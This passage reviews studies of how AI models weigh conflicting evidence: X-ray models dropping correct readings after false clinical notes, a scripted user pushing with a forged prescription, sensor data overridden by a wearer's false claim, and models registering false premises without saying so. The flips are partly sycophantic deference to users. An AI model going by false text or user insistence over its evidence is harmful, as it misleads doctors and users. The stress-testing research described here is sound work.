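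Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Modalens*, openly used full reports and avoided the problem with the labels by counting how often answers changed. They asked MedGemma-27B fourteen yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 radiographs, then replaced the radiograph with another, usually from the same patient. The answer changed in 20.9 per cent of trials without the report and in 4.3 per cent with it. For collapsed lung tissue and medical devices, however, answers changed more often with the report, because without it the model answered "yes" almost every time. In a version with one question per radiograph, a warning that the report might be wrong made no clear difference.

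A finished report therefore makes the model's answers depend much less on the image. An unchanged answer was often reasonable in this experiment, because the two radiographs had different labels for the finding in question in only 21 per cent of trials.

### When a correct reading meets a false note

*MC-CXR*, published in August 2026, starts from what a model can recognise in the image alone. A radiologist checked the labels of 240 MIMIC-CXR cases, corrected 26, and chose a plausible false finding for each case. To support the false finding, the radiologist then rewrote the indication, the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note about the current X-ray. The paper also uses two kinds of misleading image: an earlier X-ray from a different patient who did have that finding, and the current X-ray with an arrow pointing away from the real abnormality.

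Each kind of misleading information had a reliable counterpart, such as the patient's actual earlier report. Adding a condition with only the image made 11 conditions. The arrows did not suit every case, so some cases were not tested under all 11, and the total was 2,522 test items. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to choose one of 12 labels for each item.

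Lee and colleagues use two measures, both limited to cases that a model got right from the image alone:

flip rate = correct answers that become wrong with the added context ÷ correct answers from the image alone

context-aligned error rate = flipped answers that match the false finding ÷ flipped answers.

GPT-5.5 read 73 of the 240 radiographs correctly from the image alone. In a repeat run with the misleading preliminary note, 56 of those answers became wrong, a flip rate of 76.7 per cent. In the original run, 87.5 per cent of the flipped answers matched the false finding in the note. If the same share applies to the repeat run, 49 of the 73 correct answers, or 67 per cent, changed to that false finding. The other seven flipped answers would be different errors, which can occur when extra text disturbs a model without steering it towards a particular answer.

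The table gives the averages for all ten models.

| Added context | Flip rate, reliable version (%) | Flip rate, misleading version (%) | Flips to the false finding, misleading version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

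Models abandoned many correct answers even when the added material was reliable, so each misleading version needs to be compared with its reliable counterpart. Compared with the reliable versions, a false indication raised the flip rate by 14 percentage points, a false earlier report by 33 and a false note by 65. The difference for the note is so large partly because the reliable note was based on the radiologist's report on the same X-ray and so contained the answer. With the reliable note, mean accuracy over all 240 cases was 66 per cent, compared with 24 per cent from the image alone.

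The genuine indications and earlier reports did not always imply the current finding. Some flips in the "reliable" column may therefore be errors caused by genuine but outdated or incomplete text, the kind that retrieval software would supply.

Of the 956 answers that flipped after misleading text, 713 (74.6 per cent) matched the false finding. Of the 443 that flipped after misleading images, 78 (17.6 per cent) matched it, and the rest went to other labels. A wrong label picked at random from the remaining eleven would match 9 per cent of the time.

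### Few correct answers and no way to abstain

From the image alone, the ten models' accuracy ranged from 8.3 to 35.8 per cent, where random guessing among 12 labels would score 8.3. The flip rates for text include only the cases a model got right from the image, which leaves 20 to 86 cases per model. GPT-5.5 flipped in 56 of 73 cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 85 per cent. With 20 cases, the number Llama-3.2-11B got right, an observed flip rate of 50 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. These samples are too small to rank most of the models.

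Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to change. If GPT-5.5 recognised some findings and chose at random among the 12 labels for the rest, its 73 correct answers would consist of about 58 recognised findings and 15 lucky guesses. Even if the note flipped all 15 guesses, it would also have flipped 41 of the 58 recognised findings, or 71 per cent, so luck alone doesn't explain the result. Llama-3.2-11B's 20 correct answers, however, are exactly what guessing would produce, so its flip rate may not measure how often the note overrides a correct reading. The difference between text and images was 57.0 percentage points for all ten models and 55.9 for those with at least 20 per cent accuracy, so the weakest models did not create it.

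The texts may also have had more effect than the images simply because they were more explicit, as in Barua and colleagues' tests. A second radiologist checked 51 cases and confirmed that the false indications and earlier reports all implied the false finding, but there was no such check for the misleading images. An arrow pointing at healthy lung doesn't name a disease, and a model may fail to recognise the false finding in another patient's X-ray.

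The models also had to answer with a single letter. They could not abstain or report that the note and the image disagreed, and any unusable reply counted as wrong. In a free-text report, some of them might have pointed out the conflict, so the flip rates may overstate how often a false finding would reach a doctor without a warning. The flips are still evidence of a failure, because a model could always have repeated its original answer.

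The closed models ran with minimal reasoning effort, so the rates may differ for models that work through a case before answering. Telling GPT-5.5 that the current image was the primary evidence barely changed the number of flips after a false note, at 55 of 73, but telling it to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed reduced the number to 30. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable notes, so it is unclear whether the second instruction also made the model disregard correct information.

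### Radiologists given wrong information

Wrong information misleads radiologists too. In a 1993 study covered in the review by Castillo and colleagues, four readers twice examined 50 ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. When a normal X-ray came with a false history of the disease, the readers found significantly more signs of it. The history made no significant difference on the X-rays of children with bronchiolitis. In a CT study from 2000, the scan request gave wrong information in five cases, and the radiologists' reports became less accurate in three of them after they read it.

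In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and other physicians each reviewed eight X-ray cases with accurate or inaccurate advice. Inaccurate advice affected performance on every case to some degree. The gap in performance between accurate and inaccurate advice was large when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss disease.

These studies don't show whether models are more or less easily misled than radiologists. Neither Restrepo and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues asked radiologists to read the same cases with the same false text. Lotfinia and colleagues gave radiologists and models the same altered radiographs, but without misleading notes. The human studies also used different measures, and their readers could judge ambiguous images far better than a model that scores near chance. A fair comparison would use the *MC-CXR* notes and count only the cases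 that each radiologist first read correctly without them.

### Newer tests

A false document can make a model either more or less likely to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four open models with at most 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user argued for the opposite answer, and in half of the conversations also showed it a picture of a crudely forged prescription. When the user simply insisted, the prescription raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate (how often it abandoned its correct answer) from 45.9 to 89.6 per cent. But when the user cited specialists, the prescription lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate from 77.7 to 50.9 per cent. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription and kept its correct answer at first, but in 40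 per cent of these it abandoned that answer later.

There is very little evidence on the latest large models. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (October 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 difficult cases from medical practice. One case paired an image with a history written to conflict with it. All seven systems chose the correct option, but the graders failed three of them for misreading the image. The paper lists trusting a misleading history over correct imaging among the systems' recurrent failures, although one case is weak evidence that this failure recurs. No physicians took the test for comparison.

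The correct choices are also weak evidence of resistance, because the case was multiple-choice and the options may have helped. Sharma and colleagues tested six other scenarios in both multiple-choice and free-response versions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons the same system passed one version and failed the other.

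## Numerical sensor readings against a person's report

A smartwatch records the steady arm swing of someone walking, while its wearer types "I'm sitting at my desk". A program pastes both into a prompt and asks a language model what the wearer is doing. Both reach the model as text, but the sensor readings are numbers such as 0.2801, while the wearer's report is a sentence that names a possible answer.

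In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that when sensor data conflict with the wearer's report, open models nearly always side with the wearer, even when the sensor data are correct. They call this authority inversion, because the designer intended the sensor to have priority and the model gives it to the wearer. They attribute it to language models' inability to make proper use of evidence written as numerals.

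### How a number becomes tokens

Tokenisers split numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of one to three digits. The number 0.2801 becomes "0", ".", "2", "8", "0" and "1" when split by digit, and "0", ".", "280" and "1" when split into chunks of three from the left. Splits can also be irregular. *Temporal Tokenization Strategies for Event Sequence Modeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 0.076, which can become "0", ".", "07" and "6".

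*Beyond Tokenization* (2026) argues that such tokens give the model no stable signal that two numbers are close in size. For example, 0.299 and 0.300 differ by a thousandth but share no tokens after the decimal point, however the tokeniser splits them. When split into single digits, 0.299 shares its last two tokens with 0.899, a much larger number. A model has to learn from its training text that 299 comes just before 300.

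Models do learn a lot about what written dates and numbers represent. *Date Fragments* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to find the layer at which a model recognises that two differently written dates are the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probes succeeded from layer 4 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from layer 12 of one with 0.5 billion. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that earlier researchers underestimated how precisely models represent numbers because their probes were inadequate.

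The way a tokeniser splits the input may also matter less than people assume. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained tiny models to add three-digit numbers and separately varied how the inputs and the answers were split. How easily a model learned depended mainly on whether it had to produce the answer digit by digit or as a single token. Input splitting still had an effect, since among the best models that produced single-token answers, those with inputs split into digits got 98.9 per cent right, against 85.3 per cent for those that received each input number as a single token.

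Tokenisation does not fully explain authority inversion. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a Qwen model and a Llama model both failed almost completely on motion data, even though they split numbers differently. The Qwen model, but not the Llama model, did much better on health readings, which were also numerals, such as a resting heart rate of 95 with a personal baseline of 65. Training text contains plenty about a heart rate of 95, but probably very little about what someone is doing when their mean body acceleration along one axis is 0.2801.

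### Four models and 252 conflicts

The benchmark has 252 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each question, the sensor data support one option and the wearer's or resident's claim supports another. The models answered each question with no evidence, with only the sensor data, with only the claim, and with both.

Two of the four datasets, with 80 and 64 cases, contain 14 summary features of motion data, such as the mean and spread of acceleration. A third has 48 smart-home event logs, and the fourth has 60 sets of labelled health indicators. Zhang and colleagues generated all the data from statistical distributions, the layout of a real apartment and clinical reference ranges, rather than recording real conflicts. They wrote the claims from templates.

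The table shows how often each model's answer matched the sensor and how often it matched the claim when the prompt contained both. It combines the two motion datasets.

| Matched sensor / matched claim (%) | Motion features | Smart-home logs | Health indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 / 100 | 10.4 / 89.6 | 55.0 / 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 / 90.3 | 10.4 / 83.3 | 5.0 / 11.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 / 100 | 8.3 / 91.7 | 25.0 / 0 |
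| Qwen3-35B | 0 / 99.3 | 37.5 / 62.5 | 51.7 / 10.0 |

On each motion dataset, the models followed the sensor in 0 to 1.6 per cent of cases. The paper's abstract reports 576 conflict instances across four datasets, but that number is the 144 motion cases multiplied by four models. The answer matched the sensor in two of those 576 trials. The trials are far from independent, because the 80 cases in the first motion dataset come from eight pairs of activities, and the second dataset has the same structure. This dependence hardly affects the conclusion for these models and templates, because the result is so one-sided, but it makes the paper's tiny p-values meaningless as a guide to other conflicts.

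Zhang and colleagues conclude that authority inversion disappears when the readings are easy to interpret. The health results support this for the two Qwen models. GLM and Llama stopped following the person's claim, but instead of following the sensor they mostly chose an option that neither source supported, GLM in 75 per cent of the health cases and Llama in 83 per cent.

The datasets differ in subject as well as format, so Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison between them as suggestive. For a more direct test, they rewrote the same sensor data in words. This raised Llama's accuracy across all the conflicts from 4.0 to 15.5 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A similar rewrite left Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy unchanged at 15.1 per cent.

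Sycophancy could explain part of the result, since developers train most chat models to satisfy users. But the Llama model, a base model without that training, still followed the claim in 90 per cent of motion conflicts. A simpler factor is that the claim states an answer outright, while the readings need interpretation. The same difference in explicitness explained much of the apparent preference for text over images in experiments by Barua and colleagues.

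The experiment is a weak test of whether larger models do better. Qwen3-35B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the smallest of the other models.

### Two measures of influence

Zhang and colleagues looked inside the models to find out how each source affected the answer. They compared the last hidden state with and without a piece of evidence. The difference between the two is an arrow, δ, in a space of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. (They first remove the part of the arrow that only lengthens or shortens the hidden state, because the model rescales the state before it computes any scores.)

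Only a few directions in this space affect the scores of the four answer letters. Let δ_r be the part of the arrow that lies in those directions. The Context Integration Ratio is

CIR = ‖δ_r‖ ÷ ‖δ‖,

where the double bars mean length. If the readings produce an arrow of length 10 and the relevant part has length 0.6, CIR is 0.06. An arrow in a random direction would have a CIR of about √(4 ÷ 4,095) = 0.031 in the largest hidden states and 0.044 in the smallest.

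On the motion data, CIR was 0.027 to 0.080 for the sensor readings and 0.066 to 0.165 for the claims. The readings therefore changed the hidden state, but relatively little of the change affected the choice of letter. Only Llama's value was as low as chance. Qwen3-35B's value, 0.080, was almost twice its random level.

CIR doesn't measure which answer a source favours or the total size of the change, so a source with a low CIR can still influence the model. On smart-home logs, Llama followed the claims 83 per cent of the time, even though their CIR was 0.038, close to random.

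The second measure takes direction into account. The sensor force, F_s, is the amount by which the readings raise the score of the correct answer relative to the claimed one. The user force, F_u, is the amount by which the claim does the opposite. The Authority Alignment Index is

AAI = (F_s − F_u) ÷ (|F_s| + |F_u|),

which ranges from −1 to +1 and is negative when the claim pushes harder. With a sensor force of 0.2 and a user force of 1.8, it is (0.2 − 1.8) ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = −0.8. The average over the 576 motion trials was −0.805.

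The AAI does not determine the model's answer, because the model may favour one option before it receives any evidence. In the example, the two forces together move the scores 1.6 points towards the claimed answer. A correct answer that starts 1 point ahead therefore loses by 0.6, while one that starts 2 points ahead still wins by 0.4, although the AAI is −0.8 in both cases. The combined effect of two sources can also differ from the sum of their separate effects.

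Zhang and colleagues recommend the AAI as a check before a system goes into use, but its sign would have misled an engineer about two models. Qwen3-35B had a slightly positive average on smart-home logs (+0.064) but followed the claim in 62.5 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B had a negative average on health indicators (−0.217) but followed the sensor far more often than the claim. The engineer could have learned more by counting how often each model followed the sensor or the claim.

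The paper also reports that a formula combining the starting scores, the two forces and an interaction term predicts the final margin between the answers, with correlations of 0.79 to 1.00. However, the interaction term comes from the hidden state of the same run it is meant to help predict. The high correlations therefore confirm that the approximation works, but they are not evidence that anyone could forecast the answer from the two sources separately.

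### Can the models read the data at all?

When a model that can't interpret the sensor readings follows the person's claim, it is relying on the only evidence it can use, so its answer doesn't show that it treats the readings as less reliable. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing the model's accuracy with sensor data alone, which the paper gives only for all four datasets together, as 28.6 to 40.5 per cent.

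These figures are compatible with pure guessing on the motion data. An accuracy of 40.5 per cent is 102 correct answers out of 252. A model that guessed on the 144 motion questions would get about 36 right. To reach 102, it would need 66 of the other 108, or 61 per cent, which is plausible for event logs and labelled health readings. To reach an overall accuracy of 28.6 per cent, it would need only 33 per cent on those other questions.

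Zhang and colleagues partly accept this interpretation. Their title refers to models that "trust users over sensors", but in the discussion they call the problem an encoding limitation rather than a judgement about credibility. An encoding limitation fits the motion results better. The failure is still serious for anyone who builds such a system, since a wearer's mistake would decide the answer however clear the readings were. But telling the model to trust the sensor would not help if it can't read the sensor's output. The model should instead report that it can't interpret the numbers, which the four-option format did not allow.

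### A repair that reaches chance

The proposed repair, Geometric Authority Calibration (GAC), changes the model's internal activations while it answers. It runs the question twice, once with both sources and once with no evidence. In the layers where the claim has the most effect, it replaces the first run's activations with a mixture of the activations from both runs. In the reported version, most of the mixture comes from the run without evidence.

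| Accuracy in conflicts (%) | First motion set | Second motion set | Smart-home logs | Health indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 0 | 0 | 10.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GAC | 27.5 | 23.4 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 1.3 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GAC | 22.5 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 25.0 |

The abstract presents the change on motion data, from 0–1.6 per cent to 21.9–27.5 per cent, as an improvement. Random guessing among four options would average 25 per cent. With GAC, Qwen3-4B answered 37 of all 144 motion cases correctly and Llama answered 32, while guessing would be expected to get 36 right.

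This result is to be expected, because mixing in a run without evidence weakens the influence of both the claim and the readings and adds no information about the wearer's movement. GAC also reduced accuracy with sensor data alone, from 28.6–40.5 per cent to 23.0–29.0 per cent. On both motion datasets, choosing a letter at random would also have outperformed the two alternatives in the comparison, which were asking the model to reason step by step and rewriting the data in words. GAC can make a model ignore a claim, which could be useful in other settings, but the experiment does not show that it makes the model rely on the sensor readings instead.

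### Flipping answers with the answer key

The paper's strongest causal claim comes from another intervention. In 802 cases where a model had answered wrongly, the researchers shifted its hidden state, and 80.2 per cent of the answers became correct. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed none of the answers.

The researchers computed the direction of the push by subtracting the model's output weights for the claimed letter from those for the correct letter, which required knowing the correct answer. Moving the hidden state in that direction raises the correct letter's score relative to the claimed letter's by definition, and a large enough push will put the correct letter ahead. The experiment therefore confirms how the model turns hidden states into scores, but it gives no evidence about whether the model had extracted "walking" from the readings.

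The random pushes are a poor control. A random push in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so it barely affects the two scores. A better control would push towards an option that neither source supports. If that option won about as often, the 80.2 per cent would not be evidence of anything specific to the sensor.

In a third, more informative intervention, the researchers removed the part of the claim's effect on the hidden state that influenced the answer letters. Accuracy on the motion data rose from 0–1.6 per cent to 4.7–30.0 per cent, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. The claims were therefore causing many of the wrong answers. With this effect removed, the models mostly did no better than guessing, as they would if they could not read the features.

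### Other tests of raw readings

Ji and colleagues' early success with GPT-4 on motion data was not repeated in a wider test. *AnyMo* (2026) applied their method to 14 datasets, each with 4 to 32 activities, and obtained an average accuracy of 10.2 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent for uniform guessing. One possible reason for the earlier success is that GPT-4 had seen the data in training. Haresamudram, Rajasekhar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets! Implications on Human Activity Recognition Research* that language models memorise such datasets.

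More recent models do somewhat better than chance. In *AnyMo*, Gemma 4 26B averaged 18.5 per cent from the numbers and 19.7 per cent from plots of them. In *SensingAgents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify seven activities from two-second recordings by phones at five places on the body. It was right 30.2 per cent of the time from the original data, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. The paper also reports that models without signal-processing tools often invented a figure for the rhythm of a person's steps, which someone reading the explanation would take for a measurement.

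A language model can use motion data much better after training on a suitable representation. *SetCon* (2026) gives a language model specially trained tokens for motion data in place of numerals. The model's average accuracy on 13 datasets was 59.2 per cent with these tokens and 5.6 per cent without them. When the researchers swapped in the tokens from a different recording, the model named the activity in that recording 59 per cent of the time. Its answers therefore depended on the sensor data, which suggests that the weakness comes from the numerals and the lack of training on them, not from language models as such.

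Leading models also read daily health summaries far better than motion data. In *WearableQA*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, about the records of 200 real users. Each record held up to 500 days of measurements such as resting heart rate, steps and sleep. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 72.9 per cent and the weakest scored 19.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2 per cent with the records and 17.3 per cent without any of the wearable data, so it was clearly using the numbers.

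The layout of the numbers made little difference to GPT-5.4, which scored between 49.9 and 51.5 per cent with rows, columns, a Markdown table or comma-separated values. Separate plots of each signal reduced its score to 36.6 per cent, while letting it analyse the data with Python raised it to 71.3 per cent. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) found a smaller benefit from code, of up to 10 per cent, and noted that models given only the raw numbers could sometimes reach the right conclusion by rough calculation.

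Some correct answers in *WearableQA* still came more from expectation than from the data. *WearableQA* tested whether models could tell how strongly two signals were related in a user's record. GPT-5.4 was right 63.2 per cent of the time for pairs that are related by definition, such as steps and active calories. It was right only 15.0 per cent of the time for equally strong relationships that it could discover only from the record, such as resting heart rate and stress. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2 and 94.2 per cent on the same two groups, so not all models rely on expectation this way.

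These experiments show that some current models can read some kinds of numerals. None of them included a false claim from the wearer, so they don't show whether those models would keep to the readings when a person contradicted them.

### When the wearer is right

A person usually knows whether they are sitting, while readings from their watch can be misleading. The wearer might be gesturing in a meeting, or the program might have supplied readings from five minutes earlier. *Help the machine to help you* (2025) lists more ordinary causes of bad sensor data, including server crashes, missing hardware and participants who switch off a sensor for privacy. It would be sensible for a model to favor the wearer's report over the sensor data for such reasons.

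Suppose a watch identifies its wearer's activity correctly 90 per cent of the time and the wearer reports it correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the question is yes-or-no and their errors are independent, the wearer will be right in 84 per cent of their disagreements. If the question is whether the wearer exercised on a particular day last month, and the wearer remembers correctly only 70 per cent of the time, that share falls to 21 per cent.

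The reliability of self-reports varies greatly with the question. *OpenMHC* (2026) compared people's answers to repeated surveys. Answers about whether they had diabetes agreed 98.5 per cent of the time after an average of 17 weeks, while answers about sense of purpose, which can itself change, agreed 31.0 per cent of the time. *Design and Challenges of Mental Health Assessment Tools* (2025) cites research that found low agreement between self-reports and measured behaviour, as well as recall errors and a tendency to give socially acceptable answers.

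Sensor readings cannot settle some questions. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) points out that similar wearable data can reflect stress, the demands of a person's surroundings or a deliberate change of habits. A wearer who says they slept badly because of a noisy hotel provides evidence that the watch does not have.

Zhang and colleagues agree that sensor readings should not always override a person's report. They would give priority to the heart-rate sensor when checking for an irregular heartbeat, and to the person when asking how hard the exercise felt. But they reply that the models were not making such distinctions. The sensor data were correct in every case, and the models' preference changed with the format of the readings, which does not necessarily reflect their reliability.

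That reply is convincing for the motion data, where the models showed no sign of understanding the readings and so could not have weighed them. It is less convincing for the smart-home and health cases. Because the person's claim was always false, a model that always trusted the sensor would have scored 100 per cent. A fairer benchmark would include conflicts where the person is right, state how reliable each source is, and first confirm that the model can answer correctly from sensor data alone.

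## Conflicts that models register internally but do not report

When a model accepts a false statement about its evidence, its answer does not show where the failure occurred. The model may have missed the conflict between the statement and the evidence, or its hidden states may have registered the conflict without any effect on the answer. A better image encoder would help only with conflicts that the model missed.

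In one example, a film clip shows a man in a dark suit facing a younger man in a maroon polo shirt, while a woman in a red dress stands in the doorway. A user asks what colour the woman's dress is when the suited man faces the younger man "wearing a blue polo shirt". The question has a false premise, because the shirt in the clip is maroon. A model that answers only "red" does not point out the error.

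### Probes and attention heads

A linear probe is the simplest classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as questions with true and false premises, then test the probe on new examples. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to decoding brain scans, except that researchers have perfect access to every activation in a language model.

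A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), researchers altered the part of an image that a question was about. The model's output stayed the same in 40 to 97 per cent of samples, even when a linear probe on the image encoder detected the alteration. In some of those samples, the output may not have needed to change, since a detectable alteration does not always change the correct answer.

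To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it. They often change attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then passes on a mixture of their information. One head might carry a number from the question to the position where the model produces its answer. If switching off that head changes the answer, the head contributed to it.

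### Film clips with false premises

In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (May 2026) tested models that take video, sound and text together. Their benchmark, IMAVB, has 500 film clips of one to five minutes, with four questions each. The first two questions are about something visible. One has a true premise, and the other is a copy with one visual detail changed, making the premise false. The other two questions do the same for sound. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked all 2,000 against the clips and corrected 63. Each question has four ordinary answers and two that reject the premise, one for a wrong visual detail and one for a wrong audio detail.

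| | Correct, true premise, sight (%) | Correct, true premise, sound (%) | Rejected, false premise, sight (%) | Rejected, false premise, sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4 | 71.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4 | 69.0 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6 | 46.6 | 72.8 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 53.8 | 94.0 | 48.6 |

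Seven of the eight open models answered most questions with false premises as if the premises were true. None rejected more than 16.2 per cent of the false visual premises or 6.6 per cent of the false audio ones. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more false premises, but also rejected many questions whose premises were true.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the over-rejecting models became more cautious in general instead of better grounded. That conclusion seems too strong for Gemini. Even if all its mistakes on ordinary visual questions were rejections, it would have rejected only 49.8 per cent of the true premises, compared with 94.0 per cent of the false ones. It must have been able to tell many true premises from false ones.

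The other models' low rejection rates also need careful interpretation. The woman's dress is red whatever colour the younger man's shirt is, so a model that answers "red" may have ignored a mistake that does not affect the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejection is not the only acceptable response, but point out that the models always had a way to report the conflict.

They also asked the models directly whether each description was accurate, and the results were hardly better. Averaged over true and false visual premises, the seven under-rejecting models were right 50.1 to 54.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 95.4 per cent of the true premises but rejected only 5.8 per cent of the false ones. When they also asked for a short explanation, it accepted 17.6 per cent of the true premises and rejected 92.2 per cent of the false ones.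 The new wording mostly changed how readily the model answered "false" and barely improved its ability to distinguish true premises from false ones.

Longer clips made ordinary questions harder but did not affect whether the models rejected false premises. Trimming each clip to the relevant moment made little difference either, so the models had not simply lost the evidence in a long video.

### How much the probes found

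Nguyen and colleagues argue that the models often registered the conflicts without reporting them, although these results alone suggest that most of the models missed them. They call this mismatch between hidden states and answers a representation-action gap. Their evidence is that linear probes could often determine from the hidden states whether a premise was false, with up to 86 per cent accuracy when one anomalous model is excluded.

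That figure overstates how well the probes work. The test had 500 false premises and 1,000 true ones, so always answering "true" would have scored 67 per cent. Half of the true premises also belonged to questions about the other sense, which made them easier to separate from the false ones. A fairer comparison uses equal numbers of true and false premises about the same sense, so that guessing scores 50 per cent.

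| Accuracy in the balanced comparison (%) | Sight | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states, seven models | 78.8–83.4 | 66.7–70.4 |
| The same after removal of text features | 76.7–80.7 | 65.0–69.5 |
| Classifier using only the question's words | 73.4 | 71.4 |

The most important result is in the last row, where a classifier that received only the words of the question, without video or sound, detected 73.4 per cent of the visual premises correctly. It could do this because changing a detail often makes a sentence less plausible. In one question, a yellow hard hat became "bright blue". In another, an electronic music loop was described as reminiscent of a "1950s jazz club" instead of late-1980s video games, which is odd even to someone who hasn't heard the clip.

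To remove such clues, Nguyen and colleagues used a residualised probe. They used a separate text model to summarise each question's meaning as 384 numbers. They then deleted the directions in the hidden states that predicted those numbers and trained a new probe on what was left. For visual premises, the new probes still beat the words-only classifier by 3 to 7 percentage points. For sound, the probes on all seven models did worse than the words-only classifier, even before the deletion.

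The procedure leaves only weak evidence that the models registered visual conflicts. The deletion removes only what a linear formula can predict from the 384 numbers, and a classifier using those numbers alone scored 66.8 per cent on visual premises, less than the classifier using the words. A language model can estimate a sentence's plausibility much better than either classifier, and its hidden states may still contain that information after the deletion. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining signal could partly reflect plausibility.

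The eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, shows why such checks matter. A probe on its second layer separated true from false visual premises with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the output of the model's image and sound encoders, but both versions of each question came with the same clip, so that output cannot explain the difference by itself. The probe may have detected an accidental difference in the input. Nguyen and colleagues left this model out of some of their averages.

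A simple control would be to run each model on the questions without the clips and train the same probes. If accuracy stayed near 80 per cent, the probes would not need the clips. A better control would keep the question the same and change the clip, so that the maroon shirt is blue in one version. The probes could not then rely on the wording. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) avoids the problem by reading the hidden states of image tokens that come before the question. In the models it examines, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so these states cannot reflect the question's wording.

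### Feeding the signal back into the answer

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the signal was useful, using a method called probe-guided logit adjustment. A small neural network estimates from the model's hidden states how likely the premise is to be false. Before the model chooses its answer, the method raises the scores of the two rejection options by an amount that depends on this estimate and on how far those options score below the highest-scoring ordinary answer. The researchers trained the network on 500 of the 2,000 questions.

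They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on true-premise and false-premise questions. With settings that limited each model's loss of accuracy on true-premise questions to 3 points, mean balanced accuracy rose by 9.9 points, from 38.0 to about 48 per cent. On average, the models rejected about 29 per cent of false premises, up from about 11 per cent. Without the limit, balanced accuracy rose by 15.0 points, but accuracy on true-premise questions fell from about 65 to 52 per cent.

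Balanced accuracy makes these gains look larger than they are. A model that rejected every premise, choosing the visual or audio option to match the question's subject, would get every false-premise question right and every other question wrong. It would still score 50 per cent, higher than any of the eight models scored unaided.

Under the 3-point limit, the correction caught about 18 per cent more of the false premises. Random rejections that lowered the score on true-premise questions by 3 points would have caught only about 4 per cent more, so the correction did more than make the models reject at random. But the gain may not have come from information in the clips, because for seven of the eight models, the network that guided the correction was right only 70 to 72 per cent of the time, about as often as the words-only classifier. Using that classifier to guide the correction instead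 would show whether the clips contributed anything.

A trace of the signal reaches the output without help. In the seven under-rejecting models, the correct rejection option had the second-highest score for 23.0 per cent of false premises, compared with 15.2 per cent of true ones. Chance would give 16.7 per cent.

### The blue banana

The evidence is stronger when the question stays the same and only the image changes. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues showed ten VLMs pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. These pictures conflict with the models' language prior, which favours yellow for bananas. At the last layer, the pictured colour scored higher than the usual one for 58 to 96 per cent of 493 pictures, depending on the model.

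If poor perception caused the failures, the hidden states should have contained less information about the colour when models failed. The researchers measured the distance between a model's hidden states for the blue banana and for a yellow one. On average, this distance was similar in failures and successes, with ratios of 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models. Only LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters had a clearly larger distance in successes, as expected if perception were poor. Linear probes could also identify the colour from early layers, with about the same confidence whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

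This is good evidence that the models registered the colour in many of the cases they got wrong, but it doesn't prove that they linked the colour to the banana in a form they could use. The distance measures any difference between two sets of hidden states, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues note that it may reflect features merely correlated with the colour.

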